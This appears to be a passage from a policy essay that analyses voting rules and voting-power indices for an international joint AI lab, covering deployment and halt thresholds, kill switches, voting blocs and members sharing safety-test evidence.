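*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has clear voting rules, although it would restrict AI development rather than set up a joint lab. Its Executive Council would begin with the United States and China and take its own initiatives by consensus, giving each country a power to block of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3. A technical body could change the limits on AI quickly, but either country could veto its decisions, so each would have a power to initiate of 1 when striking down a new limit. A low halt threshold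 has the opposite effect, because it lets a single objection impose a restriction.

A group that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants middle-sized AI powers to build frontier models without the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for quick decisions and for leaders who can operate independently under the oversight of member states. It does not specify voting rules, which is understandable in a memo that tries not to pre-empt the founders. But quick decisions and oversight conflict if oversight includes the power to stop a training run.

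*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) would leave ultimate control with the member countries, acting through a board of their representatives. A separate expert board would advise them on scaling and deployment. It could influence decisions, but without a vote it would have no swings. The report favours making the lab a Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC, so the lab's founders could use EuroHPC's different majorities for different decisions as a model.

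*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership that is closer to MacAskill's. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together with private companies. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and later absorb other projects. If votes depended on investment, each stage would change the members' shares of the vote, as the sale of equity does in the "Intelsat for AGI".

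### The wording that matters most

The first change to make to MacAskill's draft treaty is to add the head-count requirement from his main text. This raises each ally's power to block a deployment from zero to 0.38 when only the founders vote, and it makes the result almost independent of who buys the remaining equity. The requirement should also apply to amendments, or the United States could remove it by amending the treaty.

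If the founders rejected a head count, the definition of two thirds would become the most important provision in the treaty. They could require a fixed number of votes beyond the American share, as the historical Intelsat did. A margin of eight points would require support from five other founders with equal shares, or from new members with the same number of votes.

Halting a training run needs its own clause. The exact counterpart of the main text's deployment rule would let either the United States or any four of the other founders stop a run. The United States would keep its existing power to halt, and each ally's power to initiate a halt would rise from zero to 0.38. The clause should also cover models that the project uses internally, and it should require at least the deployment majority to restart a run, because otherwise the United States could reverse the halt with an ordinary vote.

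The treaty has to specify how many founders must agree before the kill switches can be used. One is probably too few for a project that is meant to be fast, and requiring all nine would make the switches useless against the seizure they are supposed to prevent. A threshold of six would let the eight allies act against the United States, but three hesitant allies would be enough to stop them. A threshold of four would match the number of allies that can block a deployment.

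The founders should also settle how the eight allies divide their 15 points. Under Forethought's proposal, only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board of governors. If each ally's share were proportional to the size of its economy, New Zealand would have about 0.2 points and no seat, although its agreement would carry as much weight as Germany's in the head count.

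The exact size of the American share matters less than it might appear. If negotiators reduced it from 52 to 49 points, sold the other three to new members and let all the equity vote, the United States would lose its formal majority but could still pass any ordinary decision with the support of one other founder.

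## When members vote in blocs or on shared evidence

The power scores in the earlier sections assume that each government votes yes or no at random, independently of the others. Real governments would not vote this way. The eight allies in MacAskill's proposal would probably consult one another before a vote, and all nine founders would read the same safety evaluations. The five-member lab, whose members A to E hold 40, 25, 15, 11 and 9 votes, is small enough to show which results still hold when votes are not independent.

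### Two small members that always vote together

Suppose D and E agree to cast their 20 votes together on every motion. The lab then has four voters and 16 possible divisions. With a threshold of 67, a deployment passes if A and at least two of B, C and the bloc vote for it, which happens in four divisions. The bloc has a swing in two of those four, so its power to block is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for D or E alone. Its power to initiate also doubles, from 0.083 to 0.17. The lab's power to act stays at 0.25.

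The pact also affects members that did not sign it. C's power to block also doubles, to 0.5, while B's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Before the pact, A could replace B only by winning over C, D and E separately. Now A needs only C and the bloc, so B is no harder to replace than either of them.

The pact achieves much less in the halt vote. With a threshold of 25, the bloc's power to initiate a halt is 0.33, the same as D had alone. E's nine votes add nothing because C and D already had 26 votes between them, and D and E together are still five votes short without C. E had no power before the pact, so it gains if it has some say over how the bloc votes.

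How much power a member has through a bloc depends on the bloc's own rules. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) multiplies a member's power inside its bloc by the bloc's power in the larger body, using the Penrose–Banzhaf index for both. The bloc of D and E scores 0.25 on this index in the deployment vote. If the bloc always follows D, its larger member, D has the whole 0.25 and E has nothing. If it votes yes only when both members want to, each decides the bloc's vote half the time and scores 0.125, the same as without the bloc. Coleman's measures do change under that second rule. Each member's power to block rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because either can make the bloc cast all 20 of its votes against, and its power to initiate falls from 0.083 to 0.077.

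Blocs can benefit their members much more in larger bodies. Leech and Leech modelled a legislature of 100 equal members that decides by simple majority, with a single bloc that settles its position by an internal majority. A bloc member's power is greatest, at about 0.19, when the bloc has 13 members, compared with 0.08 if there were no bloc. Beyond that size, the bloc keeps gaining power but each member has less control over it. Members outside the bloc have almost no power once it has more than about 20 members. But when one bloc has 30 members and a rival bloc has more than 32, an independent member has more power than a member of the smaller bloc.

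The normalised index can make a useful bloc look like a mistake. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, asked why the four Mediterranean governments would vote together in the EU Council, which then had 15 members, if this cut their combined score from about 0.32 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that these scores were shares of the members' total power. The bloc had a 0.355 probability of deciding a vote, while the four governments' separate probabilities added up to only 0.325. Felsenthal and Machover warn that this sum has no clear meaning, since two members can be decisive in the same vote. A government considering a bloc mainly wants to know how often the bloc will decide the outcome, and has little reason to mind if other members also gain power.

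### Members that lean the same way

Now drop the pact and suppose that each member independently favours a deployment with probability 0.9. This might describe a lab that brings a model to a vote only after months of preparation. Of the eight winning coalitions at a threshold of 67, three have three members, four have four, and one has all five. The chance that a deployment passes is therefore

3 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.87.

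The power to act under the same rule is 0.25. Both figures are valid, because 0.25 is the share of all possible divisions that pass and 0.87 is a forecast based on what members want. The gap would be very large at the IMF. Leech's figure for the 85 per cent rule was about one division in 80,000, but if each member supported a motion with probability 0.9, more than 80 per cent of motions would pass, by a rough estimate.

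The power to act ranks thresholds more reliably than it predicts results. A higher threshold never adds winning coalitions, so it can't make a deployment more likely, however the members vote. But the size of the effect depends on their leanings. Raising the threshold from 51 to 80 cuts the power to act by more than two thirds, but if every member leans towards yes, the chance of passage falls only from 0.97 to 0.79.

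### Members that see the same evidence

Members who share evidence tend to vote alike even without a pact. In a simple model, the lab runs one safety test before each deployment vote and shows the result to everyone. The test is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming. Each member then votes independently, choosing to deploy with probability 0.9 after a reassuring result and 0.1 after an alarming one. Each member still votes yes half the time overall, as Coleman assumed, but any two members now agree in 82 per cent of votes instead of 50.

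The table compares the three assumptions at a deployment threshold of 67. A member "decides" when its vote determines the outcome, given the others' votes. The last three rows apply Coleman's definitions to the new probabilities.

| | Independent, 50% yes | Independent, 90% yes | Shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment passes | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| A decides | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| B decides | 0.375 | 0.243 | 0.135 |
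| C, D or E decides (each) | 0.125 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| B's power to block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D's power to block | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A's power to initiate | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The shared test cuts the chance that B, C, D or E decides the outcome by almost two thirds. When nearly everyone reacts to the test the same way, votes are rarely close, so one more vote seldom matters. A's chance stays at one half because of its veto. The others almost always leave the decision to A after a reassuring test and almost never do after an alarming one.

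A's power to initiate varies most. If members vote independently and lean towards yes, most rejected deployments fail because A voted no, and A could have changed the outcome in 78 per cent of them by voting yes. With the shared test, most rejections follow an alarming result that turned several members against the model at once, and A could have changed the outcome in only 11 per cent.

The same model can help choose a halt threshold. Suppose each member votes to halt with probability 0.9 after an alarming test result and 0.1 after a reassuring one.

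| Votes needed to halt | Halt after an alarming test | Halt after a reassuring test |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.875 | 0.003 |
| 51 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 34 | 0.997 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.198 |
| 9 | Above 0.999 | 0.410 |

If the test is accurate, a simple majority already stops 97 per cent of dangerous models. Lowering the threshold from 51 to 34 is worthwhile if a missed danger does at least four times as much harm as a needless halt. Lowering it further to 25 is worthwhile only if a missed danger does about 80 times as much harm as a needless halt, because a threshold of 34 already stops almost all dangerous models.

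A low threshold is more useful when the shared evidence is wrong or incomplete. The right-hand column gives the chance of a halt when the test misses a danger, and a simple majority almost never orders one in that case. In this voting model, the extra halts at low thresholds come from random disagreement. In a real lab, they might come from a member with its own evaluators or intelligence, which would be in the minority because it knew something the others did not. A founder that wants a low halt threshold should therefore also want members to have independent access to the lab's AI model.

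### The dispute over a priori power

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether indices that ignore preferences are useful for studying real institutions. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, imagine a Council of seven governments with equal votes, five of which must agree. The governments are numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. A standard index gives each the same power because it counts all 21 ways of choosing five governments. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would never form a majority without 5, since anything that suits both 4 and 6 also suits 5. Only three of the 21 coalitions have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, while 1 and 7 belong to one each. The index therefore overrates governments at the extremes and underrates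 those in the centre.

Felsenthal and Machover object that this test applies only to the yes side. If governments vote for whichever of the proposal and the status quo is closer to their own position, the no side can't have a gap either. That rules out the coalition of 2 to 6, whose opponents would be 1 and 7, at opposite ends of the line. Governments 3, 4 and 5 then belong to both remaining coalitions and the other four to one each, so the centre still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

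Garrett and Tsebelis also argue that indices ignore the power to choose the proposal. In 1989 the European Parliament wanted stricter exhaust standards for small cars than the Council had agreed on, and it threatened to reject the law unless the Commission adopted its amendments. The Commission gave in. The Council could then accept the stricter text by qualified majority, change it only by unanimity, or let the law lapse and leave carmakers in confusion. A majority reluctantly accepted the stricter text.

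A lab's director could use the same method. Suppose the members rank possible releases from 0, which keeps the model inside the lab, to 10, which publishes its weights. Member A prefers a 3, and the other members prefer a 6 or higher. If A judges a release by its distance from 3, it prefers any release below 6 to no release. A director who wants the widest release can propose 5.9, and A will vote for it despite having a veto. If A could write the proposal, it might get a 3.

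Felsenthal and Machover answer that analysts can combine several voting bodies into one larger voting rule and compute power for the whole. This method works for institutions that must each approve a decision, but it doesn't capture the choice of what to propose.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested whether votes behave as if they were random. If they did, elections with more voters would be much closer in percentage terms, because independent votes cancel out. The typical margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, a power of −0.5. In state-by-state results of American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Margins also shrank much less than predicted in elections to Congress and state legislatures and in national elections in Europe.

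They then removed the national swing from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the theoretical value. Swings that move many voters together therefore explain why the random model fails. These data come from mass electorates, so they don't show how strongly governments' votes would move together in a joint lab. But a safety test that every government reads would have the same kind of effect as a national swing.

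Defenders of a priori power reply that a constitution should not depend on current alliances. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Britain and Spain might be opposed on fishing but close on another issue, and that governments change. In their view, a priori power is a benchmark for measuring how much a member gains or loses from current preferences. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, describes the alternative, in which France might receive fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and Britain more because it tends to stand apart. Such a rule would look arbitrary and give no guidance on how many votes a new member should have.

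Leech also notes that some important results need no assumption about probabilities. In 2003 Spain, Mexico, Venezuela and five Central American countries shared a seat on the IMF's Executive Board. Any two of Spain, Mexico and Venezuela had a majority within the group, but none of them could reach a majority with only the five smaller countries. Those five were therefore powerless however anyone voted. In the five-member lab, A's veto at a threshold of 67 and E's lack of power at 51 also hold whatever the probabilities.

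Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing alliances. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is politically far from the national median. But they argue that treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. The shared-test model treats all five members alike, yet their votes agree most of the time.

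The defenders are right about how a lab charter should assign rights. The founders can't know which governments will be allies in ten years, so they should check for vetoes and powerless members without trying to predict alliances. But they should follow the critics when estimating how often the lab will deploy or halt models, and how often a small member's vote will matter. Members will always share evidence, so the founders can allow for it without favouring anyone.

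Measured power also depends on who counts as a separate member. *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis's rejoinder to their critics, argues that when outcomes are assumed to be equally likely, the conclusions depend on how the analyst divides those outcomes up. In the lab, B's power to block is 0.75 if D and E are counted as two independent voters and 0.5 if they are counted as one, although nobody's weight has changed. If two founders have a common foreign policy, negotiators should do both calculations.

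### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold gets the credit. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it gets the credit, so the scores add up to 1. Coleman rejected the index because it treats power as a share of a prize.

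On the Shapley–Shubik index with a threshold of 67, A scores 1/2, B scores 1/4, and C, D and E score 1/12 each. Their shares of the swings are 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, so the two methods don't differ greatly in a lab this small. But the index has a serious drawback for anyone choosing a threshold. When the threshold rises from 51 to 67, A gains a veto and loses the power to initiate, yet its score stays at 1/2.

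Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power, a member's influence over the outcome, from P-power, a member's share of a prize. P-power suits bargaining over cabinet posts, since a party outside the coalition gets none. Most of a lab's decisions involve influence, so Coleman's measures suit them better. A vote on how to divide the lab's profits or computing time, however, would be closer to dividing a prize.

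The Shapley–Shubik index can also be interpreted without assuming that members are dividing a prize. Suppose every member has the same probability p of voting yes, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Das and Rezek call this the homogeneity assumption of the American mathematician Philip Straffin. A member's chance of deciding the outcome then equals its Shapley–Shubik score. For D, at a threshold of 67, that chance is p²(1 − p) for any given p, which averages 1/12 over all values of p. Here p could represent how safe an AI model looks to everyone. Felsenthal and Machover reject such probability models as justifications for the index, but in a lab where all members read the same evaluations, the assumption is at least as plausible as independent coin tosses.

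This interpretation also explains why the two indices disagree so much in Petróczy's example, where one member has 20 per cent of the votes and many small members share the rest. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the large member decides the outcome when the small members' yes votes make up between 30 and 50 per cent of the total. If there are very many small members and they vote independently, this almost always happens. If they share a value of p, their yes votes could make up anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of the total. The share then falls between 30 and 50 per cent a quarter of the time, which matches the large member's Shapley–Shubik score of 25 per cent.

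In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2002) applied the Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices to 444 large British companies in which no shareholder had a majority. Judged against research on corporate control, the Penrose–Banzhaf index reflected differences in large shareholders' power much better. This is only weak evidence about a joint lab, because governments often coordinate and thousands of small shareholders rarely do.

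By contrast, *EU Representation at the IMF* (2009), published by Austria's central bank, favours the Shapley–Shubik index on theoretical grounds and for its empirical plausibility. It finds that the two indices diverge increasingly above a threshold of 67 per cent, and most at 85 per cent. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* supports both indices. It reports an experiment in which people with different numbers of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The two standard indices reflected the power participants actually had, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. Vote trading was the main political force in the experiment, and it resembles bargaining over a prize more than judging whether a model is safe.

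Founders can still use Coleman's distinction when members vote on shared evidence. Das and Rezek show that his measures are conditional probabilities, which an analyst can calculate for any pattern of voting, as in the table for the shared test. But the formula that gives every member the same ratio of initiating to blocking power fails under the shared test, where A's ratio is 0.11 and B's and D's are about 0.17.

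### Indices that include preferences

*Actual Voting Power of the IMF Members Based on Their Political-Economic Integration*, by Aleskerov and co-authors (2008), extends the Penrose–Banzhaf index and Coleman's power to act to account for members' preferences among coalition partners. It assumes that countries are more willing to join a coalition with partners from the same region or economic bloc.

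Most countries share a seat on the IMF's Executive Board with others, so the calculation multiplies a country's influence inside its group by the group's influence on the Board. According to Petróczy, the group led by the Netherlands has more power than the United States when a decision requires 85 per cent of the votes, whereas the classical indices rank the United States higher. Petróczy also reports that the results change little when the researchers vary how much importance they give to preferences.

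The United States still has its veto under this rule, and the Dutch-led group does not have one. The ranking shows that a group with many likely partners can belong to more of the coalitions that members would want to form. It would badly mislead a treaty negotiator who needs to know whether one state can stop a decision, but it may be more useful than a classical index to a diplomat trying to assemble a majority.

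A follow-up study in 2010 used trade between countries to estimate their willingness to cooperate. Petróczy reports that preferences mattered more as the threshold rose, especially for smaller countries. This makes sense because a high threshold requires very broad coalitions, and two members who are unlikely to cooperate can rule one out. In a lab that requires a large majority to deploy, members' relations should therefore affect deployment more than they would under a simple majority.

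### Being decisive and getting the right result

A state may care more about whether the lab makes the decision it wants than about casting the deciding vote. If all members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, a member with a Penrose index of β is on the winning side with probability (1 + β) / 2. E has no power at a threshold of 51, so the result matches its vote half the time. At 67 its index is 0.125, and the result matches its vote 56 per cent of the time.

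When members share evidence, a member with more influence need not get its way more often. With the shared test, E gets its way in 88 per cent of votes at a threshold of 51, even though its vote can never change the result. At a threshold of 67, its vote sometimes changes the result, but it gets its way in 86 per cent of votes. The higher threshold lets A alone stop deployments that E and most other members support, and E loses more from this than it gains from its own influence.

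Correlated votes can also mislead anyone who tries to measure influence from voting records. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability of a yes result when that voter votes yes, minus the probability when it votes no. An analyst who took these two probabilities from the lab's past votes at a threshold of 51 would give E a score of 0.76, even though E has no power. The score is high because E's vote reflects the test result, which also influences the other members' votes. To measure influence, the analyst has to change E's vote and keep all the other votes the same.

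Another approach, proposed in 1999 by the economists Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, measures success directly. It compares the average distance between outcomes and a member's preferred policy with the average distance for a powerless member. Felsenthal and Machover prove that if preferences and proposals are independent and spread evenly over a symmetrical range of policies, this measure equals the Penrose–Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. With realistic preferences, the measure can take account of alliances and shared opinions, but it then depends heavily on estimates of what members want, which are hard to make.

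### Influence outside the count

In many institutions, formal votes play only a small part in decisions. The IMF's Executive Board rarely votes, and the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) notes that the Board does not generally publish its discussions. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a member prevailed because of its votes, its arguments or something it could offer or withhold.

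Suppose member E of a joint AI lab holds only nine votes but makes chips that every training run needs, and the members approve runs with 67 votes. If E can withhold the chips, a run needs both the votes and E's consent. Only five of the eight winning coalitions include E, so the lab's power to act falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and E's power to block rises from 0.25 to 1. Founders can include this influence in their calculations by treating E's consent as another condition of the voting rule. E's influence lasts only as long as the lab depends on new chips, since E can't recall those already running.

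A state that hosts the computers can halt a model without a vote. It may also be able to keep the model running after the others have voted to halt it, and no voting threshold in the treaty would prevent that. Spreading the computers across several states limits the damage only if no single site can run the model alone.

Staff may matter most when members rely on shared evidence. In the model of the shared test, changing the result from alarming to reassuring raises the chance of deployment from 0.3 to 87 per cent, whereas D's vote decides the outcome less than 5 per cent of the time. If A's engineers design the test and write the report, A can influence every other member's vote without having any extra votes. Giving two members the right to commission a separate evaluation could protect small states better than a few more votes would.

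A member can also threaten to leave. If A left the lab and the rule remained two thirds of the votes, the other four would hold 60 votes and need 40. B would gain a veto because C, D and E have only 35 votes between them, and B and C could act alone with their 40. C's power to block would rise from 0.25 to 0.60, and D's and E's would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. The lab's power to act would rise to 0.31, though it might have lost most of its money, staff or chips. B and C would therefore have less reason than D and E to make concessions to keep A, unless the lab could not build a model without A.
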